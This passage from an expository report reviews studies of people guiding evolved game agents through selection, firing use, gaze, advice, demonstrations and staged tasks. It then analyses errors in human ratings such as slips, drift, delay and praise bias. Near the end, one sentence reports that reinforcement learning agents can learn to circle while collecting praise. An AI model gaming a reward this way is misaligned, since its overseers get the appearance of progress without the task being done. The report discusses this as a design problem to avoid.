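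Picking one option out of nine gives at most 3.2 bits of information. According to *Interactive Neuroevolution*, single users may lose interest within 10 to 20 generations if nothing interesting appears, so a session with one pick per generation might provide no more than 32 to 63 bits. That is very little information for specifying a controller, so the rest has to come from the mutations and from how the game and the inputs constrain what Mario can do.

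The users nevertheless evolved very diverse behaviours. Mautschke mentions people who tried to breed a Mario that killed every enemy or collected every coin. The users' controllers travelled as far as controllers evolved with a fitness function. A two-page companion paper, *Interactive Super Mario Bros Evolution* (2016), likewise says the two groups performed similarly well. Mautschke says the users did slightly better, which is more than the researchers claimed.

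The equal distances are good evidence that choosing by eye can produce a competent controller, since users were free to pursue other aims and their controllers still got as far as the automatic ones. But distance is easy to see. A Mario who gets stuck at the first wall makes a dull animation, so even people who never thought about distance would tend to reject him. The study therefore tests human judgement where a rough version of the goal is obvious to anyone watching. It is much weaker evidence that people can select for qualities that viewers might disagree on or fail to notice.

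The result also depends on how much evolution the automatic method was allowed. In another study that Mautschke describes, by Foley and Kuhn, automatic methods evolved 100 controllers for the same game over 1,000 generations and tested each one on 25 levels, a total of 2.5 million runs. Matching a short automatic run would show that people choose about as well as a formula when both get few trials, but not that they could match a formula that a computer can apply millions of times.

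The other main result, diversity, is harder to interpret. Different users may have ended up with different Marios because they wanted different things, or because they started from different random networks and followed whatever turned up. One check would be to have a program choose at random among the nine animations and see how varied the results were. Another would be to ask users beforehand what they were aiming for, then have strangers match the finished controllers to the descriptions. A search that rewards one fixed quantity is also expected to produce less variety than a group of people with different tastes, so a harder test would be to compare the users with an automatic search that rewards variety itself.

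### Breeding the weapons that players fire

Even with nine animations per generation, the user still has to stop and choose. Another approach is to treat what people do anyway as a judgement, without interrupting them. Hastings, Guha and Stanley (2009), in *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game*, did this in an online space game for up to 32 players. They argued that constantly asking players what they liked would spoil the game.

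Each weapon in Galactic Arms Race contains a small neural network that steers its particles. On every frame, the network takes each particle's position and distance from where it was fired, and outputs the particle's velocity and colour. All the evolved weapons fire bursts of the same strength with the same number of particles, so evolution changes only the pattern. Some patterns spread out to hit crowds, some stay narrow to hit distant targets, and some form a wall that blocks enemy fire.

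A ship holds three weapons. When a player destroys an enemy base, a new weapon appears with a small preview of its firing pattern. The player can leave it or take it in place of one of the three. This choice has four possible outcomes, so it gives up to 2 bits of information, and it decides which weapons remain in the population. How much the player fires each weapon then determines how much it breeds. A weapon gains fitness at a constant rate while the player fires it, and the player's other weapons lose fitness at the same rate. Fitness stays between 1 and 1,000.

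Eighty percent of new weapons are mutated copies of existing ones, which the program chooses with probability proportional to fitness. Another 10% come from a collection the designers evolved in advance, and the last 10% are random. If only one person is playing and their weapons have fitnesses of 600, 300 and 100, those weapons have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being chosen as the parent.

This collected more judgements than any panel of animations could. In about two months, the official server had 1,007 player accounts and generated 379,081 weapons, of which players picked up about 35%. Players fired more than 23 million shots. The average weapon had 16 generations of ancestors, and the longest line had 98.

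Players clearly preferred the evolved weapons to their starter weapons, which fire in a straight line. Starter weapons made up only 4% of those held by players above level 50, even though the game paid players to trade evolved weapons for them. But a gun that only fires straight is easy to improve on, and no comparison group received only random weapons, so the figures don't show how much selection by firing contributed. Hastings and colleagues proposed making that comparison in a later experiment, with players rating their weapons. The ratings would also have shown whether players liked the weapons they fired most.

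### When use differs from liking

How often players fire a weapon may not reflect how much they like it. Hastings and colleagues recognised two problems with simply counting shots. Some weapons, such as those that build walls, need more shots than others to be effective, and people who play a lot would have too much influence. They made unused weapons lose fitness mainly to deal with the first problem, and set the limit of 1,000 to deal with the second.

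The loss rule does not seem to solve the first problem. Suppose a player alternates between two weapons, killing one enemy with each. The first weapon takes five bursts to kill an enemy and the second takes one. If each burst moves fitness by one point, the first weapon gains five points and loses one for each pair of kills, while the second gains one and loses five. The first weapon's fitness will rise to the maximum and the second's will fall to the minimum, although the player relies on them equally and the second is the better weapon.

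The rule also puts players who like variety at a disadvantage. Someone who fires three weapons equally often raises each one's fitness a third of the time and lowers it two-thirds of the time, so all three fitnesses fall towards 1. A weapon's fitness rises steadily only if its owner fires it more than half the time. In a shared game, where weapons breed in proportion to fitness, a player with one favourite weapon has far more influence than a player with three.

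Players also use weapons for reasons other than liking them. A player surrounded by enemies fires whatever blocks bullets, even if they would rather use something else. People also keep using a weapon out of habit, or try a strange one a few times out of curiosity. Hastings and colleagues thought that players might sometimes choose a weapon for its looks over a more powerful one. They considered it an advantage that the program could breed whatever people used without having to determine whether looks or power mattered more.

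That is reasonable when the aim is to supply more of what people use. In Galactic Arms Race, the weapons players favoured changed over time, and Hastings and colleagues concluded that offering new alternatives mattered more than finding the best weapon. The ambiguity matters more when a designer wants a particular quality, because firing records do not distinguish a beautiful weapon from a convenient one.

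### Looking as a judgement

People can give feedback just by looking, which takes even less effort than firing a weapon. In *Hands-free Evolution of 3D-printable Objects via Eye Tracking*, Cheney, Clune and colleagues (2013) showed people 15 rotating shapes at a time, in three rows of five. NEAT evolved the networks that defined the shapes. An eye tracker below the monitor recorded the person's gaze, and each shape's fitness was the number of milliseconds they had spent looking at it. As soon as one shape reached 1,000, the next generation of 15 appeared.

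In one part of the experiment, researchers gave people a target, such as a small red cone, and told them to pay attention to the shapes that most resembled it. In most of these trials, people felt they had succeeded. One person felt they had reached a small red cone after 3 generations, while another trial took 39 generations to reach a small blue oval. Each generation requires at least 1 but less than 15 seconds of looking, so even the 39 generations took less than ten minutes of attention.

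Cheney and colleagues suggested that gaze might work better than clicking because it scores every shape a person looks at, whereas a click gives information only about the chosen ones. They added that unusual things attract the eye involuntarily, which might push evolution towards new shapes. They planned to compare gaze with a version in which people clicked on shapes with a mouse, giving each selected shape a fitness of 1,000 and every other shape 1. Their preliminary results did not include this comparison, so they show that steering by eye is possible but not that it is faster or less tiring.

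The second reason is also an objection, because if an odd shape attracts attention whether or not the person wants it, the program will breed from it even when the person is looking for a plain red cone. People may also look longest at something they find ugly or cannot make out. And because the generation ends once the person has spent one second looking at any one shape, they may never see some of the 15. Those unseen shapes receive the minimum fitness of 1, which ranks them below shapes the person glanced at and rejected.

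Some of the same researchers had also tried to measure liking more directly, with a consumer headset that records brain activity. The recordings were too noisy to detect a signal, even when a person strongly liked or disliked an object.

Galactic Arms Race and the eye-tracking study both evolve objects rather than agents, which is unusual among games with neural networks. *Player-AI Interaction* (Zhu, Risi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 38 such games and found that the networks produced behaviour in 89% and content, such as weapons or flowers, in 11%. People can take in a shape or a weapon's preview quickly, but an agent may do nothing revealing until it meets an enemy or reaches a wall.

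Attention is also harder to interpret when there are agents on the screen. Players watch a character that is attacking them or a robot stuck in a corner without necessarily wanting to see more of either. Use might be a better signal of preference in games where players choose companions or assemble a team, but they might keep sending out a dependable robot whose behaviour they find dull.

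## Advice, demonstrations and staged tasks

A person who chooses or scores robots can react only to behaviour that evolution has already produced. NERO robots trained to run to a flag get stuck the first time a wall stands in the way, and they need about a minute to learn to go round it. Anyone watching sees the solution at once, but cannot convey it by choosing or scoring until a robot happens to go round the wall. The person could instead write the solution as a rule, take the controls and demonstrate it, or start the robots on an easier exercise.

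### From a rule to a piece of network

Yong, Stanley and colleagues (2006), in *Incorporating Advice into Neuroevolution of Adaptive Agents*, added written rules to NERO. Their program turns each rule into a small network and inserts it into controllers that are already evolving.

For example, suppose the three-sensor character from the start of this report has weights of 0 for the wall, −1 for the flag on the left and 1 for the flag on the right, so it finds flags but ignores walls. The player writes "if the wall reading is above 0.5, turn right". The program adds a hidden node that multiplies the wall reading by 20, subtracts 10 and puts the result x through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A wall reading of 0.8 gives x = 6 and an output of 0.998, while a reading of 0.2 gives x = −6 and an output of 0.002, so the node acts as a switch. The program then connects the node to the controller's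 output with a weight of 2.

When the left flag reading is 0.5 and there is no wall, the sum is still −0.5 and the character turns left. When the wall reading rises to 0.8, the switch adds about 2, the sum becomes 1.5 and the character turns right. The old weights have not changed, so the character still finds flags.

When a rule joins two conditions with "and", the program adds a node that switches on only when both hold. For an "else", it adds a node that is on when the condition does not hold. Rules can therefore send the character around a wall on different sides depending on where the flag is, which the original three weights could not do. The language also allows rules that repeat an action until something happens, but Yong and colleagues tested only if-then rules.

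NEAT suits this method because it already adds nodes and connections by mutation. The program takes the best agent from each of the top five species, adds the rule to its network and makes four slightly mutated copies of each modified agent. These 20 agents replace the worst 20 of the 50 in the game. The player also sets a confidence value between 0 and 1. At a confidence of x, the advised part of the network has a 1 − x chance of mutating each time the agent reproduces, so at 1 it never changes.

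In the test, the robots already knew how to run to a flag but had never encountered a wall. Each lived for 5.5 seconds, and the shortest path to the flag took 3 to 5 seconds, so there was little time for mistakes. The rule sent them round the right side of the wall. After 450 generations, an average of about 11 of the 50 unadvised robots were reaching the flag, compared with 13 when the players' confidence was 1, which is a small difference for only three runs.

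The researchers then moved the flag so that only robots going left could reach it in time, which made the rule wrong. The unadvised robots took over 200 generations longer to adapt than the advised ones. Yong and colleagues found that evolution had kept the advised part of the successful networks but changed its right turn to a left turn. In the small example above, changing the switch's weight from 2 to −2 would do this. The character still needs to detect the wall, and only its response has to change.

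That explains the result when confidence was 0.5, the setting at which the robots adapted fastest. But when confidence was 1, evolution could not alter the advised part, and the robots still adapted faster than the unadvised ones. Perhaps new connections elsewhere in the network overrode the rule, or perhaps any extra hidden nodes would have helped, regardless of the rule. A third population with randomly chosen nodes added would have tested this second possibility, but the experiment compared only advised and unadvised robots. When the flag later moved back to the right, all the populations relearned the old route equally well.

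Writing a rule is worthwhile only if it takes less time than evolving the behaviour, and networks evolve the ability to go round a wall in about a minute. Advice is more useful when the solution is a strategy that random variation rarely finds. *Interactive Neuroevolution* gives the example of hunters that chase their prey in circles until a rule gets them to drive it into a corner.

A formal language also puts many people off. *Learning from Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, 2016) used ordinary sentences to teach a reinforcement learning agent to play a Mario game. People could write that Mario should jump over chasms without specifying how the agent would detect one. The program had to classify each sentence as advice or a warning, since "do not fall into chasms" also mentions falling into chasms.

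### Taking the controls

Many people can steer a character round a wall even though they could not write the rule for doing so. To use such a demonstration, the program has to turn the recorded path into changes in a network's weights.

In *Human-Assisted Neuroevolution Through Shaping, Advice and Examples*, Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2011) recorded the character's position at every step and cut the path into 10-step segments. Each network had 10 steps to follow the first segment. If it stayed close to the path, it went on to the next segment. If it strayed too far, the program trained it on that segment by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error. The correct outputs for this training were the actions that would have produced the recorded path.

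For example, suppose the wall reading is 0.8, the left flag reading is 0.5 and the person turned right, which the program records as an output of 1. A controller with weights of 0.2 for the wall and −1 for the left flag gives 0.16 − 0.5 = −0.34, a left turn. The error is 1.34. For a network this simple, the correction to each weight is

change in weight = learning rate × error × sensor reading

With a learning rate of 0.5, the wall weight rises by 0.54, to 0.74, and the left flag weight rises by 0.34, to −0.66. The same readings now give about 0.26, so the character turns right. The correction also unintentionally weakens the character's attraction to flags on the left. Training on other segments, in which the person did turn towards the flag, has to restore it.

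The program writes the new weights back into the network's genome, so the network's offspring inherit what it learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance. Animals do not pass on skills this way, but a program can copy the learned weights directly. Without this step, every child would have to learn the demonstration again from its parent's original weights.

Reaching a target adds 1 to a network's fitness, while following the demonstrated path closely adds at most 0.1. A network that finds its own way to the target therefore scores higher than one that copies most of the path but never arrives. This weighting matters because people steer characters clumsily, and a system that rewarded only imitation would preserve their detours.

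Bryant and Miikkulainen (2007) used human examples and inherited learning in a strategy game to produce behaviour that looks intelligent to an observer but is hard to capture in rules or measurements. *Learning by Viewing* (Feldmeier and Fraser, 2023) used recorded play to evolve networks that test small games written in Scratch, a programming language for young learners. Whenever NEAT is about to change a network's weights, the program chooses at random between an ordinary mutation and gradient training on the recordings. On eight games, this cut the search time from five hours to 52 minutes.

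They kept the ordinary mutations because recordings of human play have gaps. People play to win and may lose only by accident, so they may leave few examples of losing. A tester also needs to reach the code that runs when a player loses. *EvoRobogami* (2022) found a similar limit when people contributed whole robot designs to the starting population. A balance of human and random designs worked best, and the human designs helped most on problems that people found intuitive.

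A demonstration is most useful when evolution is stuck. A robot that has to get past an obstacle may walk straight up to it and stay there, because every small change of course takes it further from the goal. If all the robots do this, a person choosing among them has no good option. In *Avoiding local optima with user demonstrations and low-level control*, Celis, Hornby and Bongard (2013) had users with no special expertise directly control a simulated legged robot in such a task. Their system did better than most variants of two automatic methods, one of which used a fitness function designed to remove the trap, but some version of that function did at least as well without demonstrations. They also note that demonstrating is more tiring than choosing, so the system stores and reuses each demonstration.

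### Making the task harder in steps

In a staged task, the person changes the exercise instead of the networks. Many researchers call this shaping. NERO players do it when they train a team against one turret before adding a second. Karpov and colleagues built a more controlled version in which users could add, remove, move and resize walls and targets, or change the speed and path of a moving target.

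In one of their tasks, an agent had to collect four resources from behind two walls in a limited time. The simplest way to stage it is to remove every resource except the one the agent should collect first, wait until the agents reach it reliably, then put the next one back. With one resource, the agent's target sensors indicate a single direction, whereas with all four they add their readings together and give a new network a confusing signal about where to go.

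Staging works only if the skill learned in the easy version is still useful in the hard one. In another task, the target ran in a circle. The obvious way to make this easier is to slow the target down, so that agents can catch it by running straight at it. At full speed, the target moves on before they reach it, so they must head for where it is going to be. Practice on the slow target therefore teaches agents a habit they have to unlearn.

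Changing the task can also block a bad solution. Hornby and Bongard (2015), in *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems*, describe a robot that was meant to swing underneath a row of rungs. Some controllers instead swung the robot up between the rungs and walked it along the top. A user can prevent this by putting planks just above the rungs. Alternatively, the user can compare pairs of robots and repeatedly choose the one that swings properly, even if it soon falls off and the other walks further. The planks block walking in every later trial, whereas each comparison covers only two robots, so the user has to keep making them. Hornby and Bongard call the number of preferences required from users the major problem with methods of this kind.

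### Sixteen students and three tasks

Karpov and colleagues compared the three kinds of help in one experiment. Sixteen first-year students tried to get agents to go round an obstacle, reach the circling target and reach the four resources. The students had heard a lecture on neuroevolution and had some experience of it in a game. Each student used scripting, which meant writing rules for the entire behaviour without any evolution, and one of the three kinds of help, with NEAT evolving a population of 50. They had up to 30 minutes for each task with each method. The researchers also ran evolution 30 times on each task without help.

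Unassisted evolution beat scripting on all three tasks, and on each task one kind of help beat unassisted evolution. Demonstration worked best for getting round the obstacle, advice for intercepting the circling target, and staging for gathering resources. Karpov and colleagues attribute this to the tasks themselves, since a path round a wall is easy to show, the way to intercept a target is easier to state as a general rule, and collecting four things divides naturally into stages.

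The explanation is sensible, but the groups were tiny:

| Method | Attempts at the obstacle | Attempts at the circling target | Attempts at the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Demonstration | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Staging | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Advice | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Even these figures are too high. The published results leave out each student's first combination of task and method, because students did better once they were used to the interface. Sixteen students with at most five remaining combinations each could have made only 80 attempts, but the table adds up to 88, so it must include some of the excluded attempts. The win for advice at the circling target therefore comes from at most three students.

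The measure of success is also unstable for small groups, because it divides the total time that everyone spent by the number of solutions. If three students use advice, and two finish in 5 and 10 minutes while the third fails after 30, the result is 45/2 = 22.5 minutes per solution. If the third had succeeded after 12 minutes, the result would have been 27/3 = 9 minutes.

With three kinds of help, at least one is also likely to beat unassisted evolution by luck. If each were exactly as good as unassisted evolution, and equally likely to score above or below it, at least one would beat it on a given task 7 times in 8. This would happen on all three tasks about two times in three. The finding that some kind of help beat unassisted evolution on every task is therefore weak evidence that help works.

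The differences between methods on the circling target are more convincing. Everyone who used advice solved it, and nobody who used staging did. If the method made no difference, the chance that all three successes among nine students would fall in the advice group is one in 84. If the exclusions removed one student from each group, the chance is still only one in 21. The result also fits the earlier point about slow and fast targets. Nobody solved this task by scripting either, although more students tried.

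Scripting's poor results are limited evidence about scripts in general. The students were beginners with half an hour to work in an unfamiliar language, and a professional developer would have had longer. The comparison with advice is still useful because both used the same language. Evolution could fix a slightly wrong rule given as advice, but a mistake in a script stayed until the student found it.

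The comparison with unassisted evolution was also uneven because those runs never paused and used a mode without graphics, which was four to five times faster. Students could use this mode too, but they spent part of their time writing rules, driving agents, watching and thinking. The human-assisted methods that beat unassisted evolution therefore did so with far fewer trials, as Karpov and colleagues point out, which would be valuable where trials are expensive, as with physical robots. However, 30 minutes of unassisted evolution takes none of a person's time, and someone with ten computers can leave ten runs going at once.

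All three tasks also had a good fitness function, since a program can easily check whether an agent reached a target. The study therefore measured how much people can speed up evolution towards a goal already expressed as a fitness function. When no one can write such a function, there is no unassisted evolution to compare with.

### Which method people liked

After the experiment, the students rated the methods from 0 to 10. Demonstration scored highest overall, followed by scripting, staging and advice. Some ratings matched the results, such as a low rating for staging on the circling target. But scripting came second despite its failures, and advice came last although it had done best on one task. Karpov and colleagues suspect that the students were partly rating how easy or enjoyable each method was, and say that demonstration scored well because it was the most fun.

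This is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks users whether an interactive system worked. Enjoyment still matters because people spend more time on a tool they like, but researchers have to measure it separately from success.

### Help compared with ratings

A rating requires the least knowledge, because the person only has to recognise better behaviour. Someone can prefer a NERO robot that backs away while shooting even if they had never thought of that tactic.

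To give advice, the person must know what to do and how the agent senses the world. One of the sample rules in the 2011 study begins "if s9 > 0.5", which means nothing to someone who does not know that sensor 9 detects walls. Giving a demonstration doesn't require this knowledge, but the person must be able to do the task with the controls provided. Most people could not steer each joint of a six-legged robot well, though they could easily see which of two robots walks better. To stage tasks, the person needs some idea of why the agents are failing and which easier exercise would lead towards the real task.

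In return, these methods can convey much more information. Picking one animation out of nine gives at most 3.2 bits, while a demonstration of 200 steps, with a left or right turn at each, could give up to 200. The true figure is far lower because people usually keep turning in the same direction. A demonstration also shows what to do at particular moments, which a rating of a whole trial does not.

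Ratings and demonstrations can complement each other. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) describes a system that learns roughly what a person wants from demonstrations, then refines that estimate by asking the person to compare behaviours. In simulations, the system was significantly more efficient than a standard method that used comparisons alone.

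Advice and staging cannot replace ratings when the goal is hard to define. Evolution could turn the bad advice about the wall into good advice because the fitness function kept scoring the robots on whether they reached the flag. If the goal is for a guard to seem alert, a player can write a rule that makes it look around, but someone still has to watch the guard and judge whether it seems alert or just restless.

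### Letting the system ask

All these methods leave the person to work out what help the agents need. In 2012, Karpov and colleagues proposed that the system ask for help. *Interactive Neuroevolution* describes how this might work. The program would look for situations that the agents have rarely met, that seldom lead to success, or in which agents in the population choose different actions. It would skip situations that earlier advice covers. It could then show the person a half-written rule to complete, or put an agent in the situation and ask for a demonstration. If progress had stalled, it could suggest moving a slider or undoing an earlier simplification.

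Suppose 26 of 50 controllers turn left at a wall and 24 turn right. The program would show the person the wall and the unfinished rule "if the wall reading is above 0.5, turn ___". The person no longer has to notice the problem or know the sensor's name, and one answer can affect many agents.

However, agents can disagree without needing help. A NERO team is harder to defend against when its robots approach from several directions at once, and a player who answered "right" would send them all the same way. So the program would need to check whether the agents that disagree are also failing. The textbook, published in 2025, still describes such a system as a future possibility.

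## Errors in human ratings

When no formula can score a controller, evolution depends on people's ratings, and those ratings contain errors. For example, a player breeding guards to seem alert might watch several and score a worse one above a better one. This can happen in at least seven ways.

| Source of error | How it distorts selection | Does repetition cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck: an intruder happened to walk straight into the guard's view | Lucky agents breed | Yes, if the agent plays again |
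| Slips: the player misclicked or overlooked something | Some parents are random choices | Yes, if each slip is independent |
| Drift: the player has become stricter since the start | Agents rated early keep inflated scores | No |
| Context: the guard appeared next to a terrible one | Agents gain or lose because of their neighbours | Only if the neighbours change |
| Reaction delay: the praise came a moment too late | The wrong action or agent gets the credit | No, if the delay is regular |
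| Fatigue: the player has stopped watching carefully | Slips and lazy habits increase | No, it adds to the fatigue |
| Disagreement: another player has a different idea of "alert" | Evolution pulls towards several goals at once | No |

Repetition works best against luck and slips, which are also the easiest errors to describe mathematically.

### A model of random slips

The usual model of a choice between two agents, A and B, is

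P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/s))

Here u_A and u_B are the agents' utilities, or how good each agent is by this person's own standard. The number s, in the same units, measures how much the person's impressions vary between judgements. Setting s to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, which *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) and many others fit to human preferences.

If the two agents are equally good, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 0.5. If A is better by s, the person picks A 73% of the time. A lead of 2s raises this to 88%, and a lead of 3s to 95%. The person therefore makes most of their mistakes when the agents are nearly equally good, which is also when mistakes do the least harm.

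Only the ratio (u_A − u_B)/s affects the choice, so nobody can tell from choices alone whether a person is careless or the agents are nearly the same. This becomes a problem as evolution proceeds, because the agents on the screen become more alike. A person with s = 1 picks the better agent 88% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2, even if they pay just as much attention.

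Adding the same amount to both utilities does not change the comparison, so a rater's generous mood does not matter when they judge two agents side by side. The model also assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones, which is reasonable for slips but not for drift, fatigue or a habit of preferring whichever agent moves fastest.

### A knockout among eight agents

Small errors add up when a choice takes several steps. Suppose a person chooses among eight agents through a three-round knockout, making seven comparisons in total. The best agent wins each comparison with probability 0.75, which in the model means it leads every other agent by 1.1s. It must win three in a row to be chosen, so its chance is 0.75³ = 0.42. That is better than the 0.125 from a random pick, but the person will still choose a different agent 58% of the time.

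Now suppose the person judges each pair three times and the majority decides. The best agent wins a comparison if it wins all three judgements or exactly two:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

With three judgements per comparison, its chance of winning the knockout rises to 0.84³ = 0.60. This takes up to 21 judgements, or about 17 on average if the third is skipped when the first two agree. With five judgements per comparison, the chance is 0.72, and the knockout takes up to 35 judgements.

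Repeating judgements may be a poor use of a person's patience. The same 21 judgements could cover three generations of single-judgement knockouts, each with a 0.42 chance of finding the best agent. If the next-best agent is almost as good, losing the best one does little harm, and two more rounds of mutation may improve the agents more than a better choice in one round. Repetition is more useful when one agent has a skill that its rivals lack, because a single mistake could remove that skill from the population.

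Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, notes that a knockout tournament reliably identifies only the winner. Even if the person never makes a mistake, the second-best of eight agents in a random draw has a 3 in 7 chance of meeting the best before the final and being eliminated early. The order of elimination is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing several parents.

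### Watching again or playing again

Repeated judgements correct for luck only if the agents play again. Suppose guard A catches the intruder in 80% of trials and guard B in 60%, and a judge who makes no mistakes sees one recording of each. Only A succeeds 32% of the time, and only B succeeds 12% of the time. In the remaining 56%, both succeed or both fail, so the judge has to guess and picks A half the time. The judge therefore picks A 32 + 28 = 60% of the time, and watching the same recordings again would not change this. With three fresh trials for each guard, the judge would pick A about 70% of the time.

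It also helps to test all the agents in a generation under the same conditions. Takagi describes a test in which people bred ways of processing speech. When they heard the same recording throughout, comparing the candidates was easy but boring. When each candidate processed a different recording, it was hard to separate the effects of the processing from those of the recording. People did significantly better when every candidate in a generation used the same recording and the next generation used a new one. For game characters, this would mean giving all the agents in a generation the same map and changing the map between generations.

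### How consistent people are

A designer can measure slips by asking the same question twice without telling the person. If someone picks the better of two agents with probability p each time, their two answers agree (both right or both wrong) with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 62.5% for p = 0.75.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally hard and there were no ties, this would mean p = 0.8, so the 0.75 in the knockout example is realistic. As the choice model predicts, participants were less consistent when they had called an answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better". The researchers therefore used only the "much better" choices to test their models. Someone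 evolving controllers could not rely on such choices for long, because most comparisons become close after a few generations.

People give more consistent ratings when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in the opposite order, every rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test on such a short scale, but similarity is probably also easier to judge than quality.

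Hidden repeats can also separate random slips from drift in a rater's standard, because slips go in both directions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, including whether they found them annoying. Each saw 80 items twice. One person gave 61 items the same label both times, changed three to "annoying" and changed four from "annoying" to something else, which looks random. The other gave 67 items the same label, but the share of items from 2026 papers that they called annoying rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a check within a single session would have missed the change.

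Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out when a program averages them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections of ratings for training chatbots. In one, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were, and the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

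Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. Part of the link may be arithmetical, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Their result shows that a designer cannot assume unreliable raters differ from reliable ones only by random noise, although it doesn't establish which group's scores were closer to the truth.

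### Ratings that depend on what came before

The people in those studies all judged text. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) studied feedback to agents. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, the person moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from electric shocks to treats.

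The dog was not really learning. In the first two rounds, it walked across the green squares, took a detour around them or took the best route, depending on the person's group. In the third round, every group saw it take the detour. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that round, which was identical for everyone.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
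|---|---|---|
| Walked across the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the dog for taking the detour if it had previously done worse, and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback reflects an action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of what the agent currently does. If crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10, the detour has an advantage of 4 for the dog that had crossed the squares, 0 for the dog that had always taken the detour and −4 for the dog that had known the best route. This predicts the change from praise to punishment, but it also predicts a rating of about 0 for the dog that always took the detour, which in fact had the lowest mean rating. People may have been punishing that dog for failing to improve, although its ratings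 did not differ significantly from those of the dog that had known the best route.

Takagi similarly notes that people rate each generation by its own standard, so scores from distant generations are not comparable. This causes errors when a program compares new scores with old ones. Suppose an agent scored 8 in the second generation because it was the first to walk straight, and a much better agent scores 6 in the tenth. A program that stores the highest-scoring agent so far will keep the worse one. Asking people to score each agent three times in its own generation would not help, because the other agents in that generation would influence all three scores. The program has to show people the old agent again, next to the new one.

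The order of the options within a comparison can also affect ratings. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people comparing audio clips were biased by which one they heard last. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no preference for the first or second of two written answers, which people could reread. Recordings of agents shown one after the other are more like audio clips, so a program should randomise their order and let people replay them.

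### Feedback that arrives too late

A person giving feedback to a moving agent needs time to react, about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. The robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would have made roughly 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback arrived.

Suppose a guard turns towards a noise and always bumps into a wall half a second later. The player praises the turn, but the program applies the praise to the bump. Because the bump always follows the turn, further praise only strengthens the mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues' program instead applies feedback to what the robot did a fixed number of steps earlier, and spreads some of it over the steps before that.

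According to *DQN-TAMER* (2018), the delay in feedback varies with the person's concentration and the complexity of the scene, so a fixed correction can't be exact. The paper also found that late feedback could do more harm than good if a learning program treated it as immediate. The problem mostly disappears when people judge whole recordings after watching them, as in the Super Mario study. It remains when a NERO player punishes a robot just after it returns to the factory, because the robot may already have a different network.

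### Judging the last action or suggesting the next

Delay may also explain a large difference between two ways of teaching. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) asked 20 students with no experience of machine learning to help an agent with the Mountain Car task, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The researchers explained the solution to everyone. Ten students then gave evaluative advice, saying whether the car's last action was right or wrong. The other ten gave informative advice, telling it to go left or right next. They had half a second at each step to respond, and could adjust this limit.

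The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the evaluations, and the students who made suggestions advised the car on more than twice as many steps. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for persistence is weaker. When Bignold and colleagues measured advice as a share of the steps available, the difference had a p-value of 0.11, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine if the two groups were the same. They counted it as significant by setting their threshold at 0.1146, which was exactly the p-value of another result in the study. Each student also saw only one attempt, so the experiment provides little evidence about who would keep giving advice for an hour.

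Bignold and colleagues think the evaluations were less accurate than the suggestions because many arrived a step late. The right direction in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so a late "go left" is still correct. But an untrained car changes its action almost at random, so a late "wrong" often applies to an action that was right. The suggestions were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, which fits this explanation. If they are right, the suggestions' advantage might shrink in a game where the right action changes quickly.

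On average, 66% of the evaluations were positive, and every student gave more praise than criticism. Bignold and colleagues say this confirms earlier findings, including those of Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), that people prefer rewarding agents to punishing them. But the percentage alone does not prove a bias, because an unbiased judge would have praised the car just as often if it was right two-thirds of the time. Testing for bias requires comparing the share of actions that students praised with the share that were right. Students could also stay silent, and they may have done so more often after a bad action.

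A bias towards praise does little damage if each agent receives one score and the program only ranks them, but it matters more if the program adds up feedback during a trial. With 66% praise at +1 and 34% criticism at −1, an agent gains about 0.32 per judgement regardless of what it does. An agent that wanders for 30 judgements would score about 10, while one that reaches the goal after 9 would score about 3. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where agents can learn to go round in circles collecting praise. Dividing the total by the number of judgements removes this reward for being slow.

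### Fatigue and coarse scales

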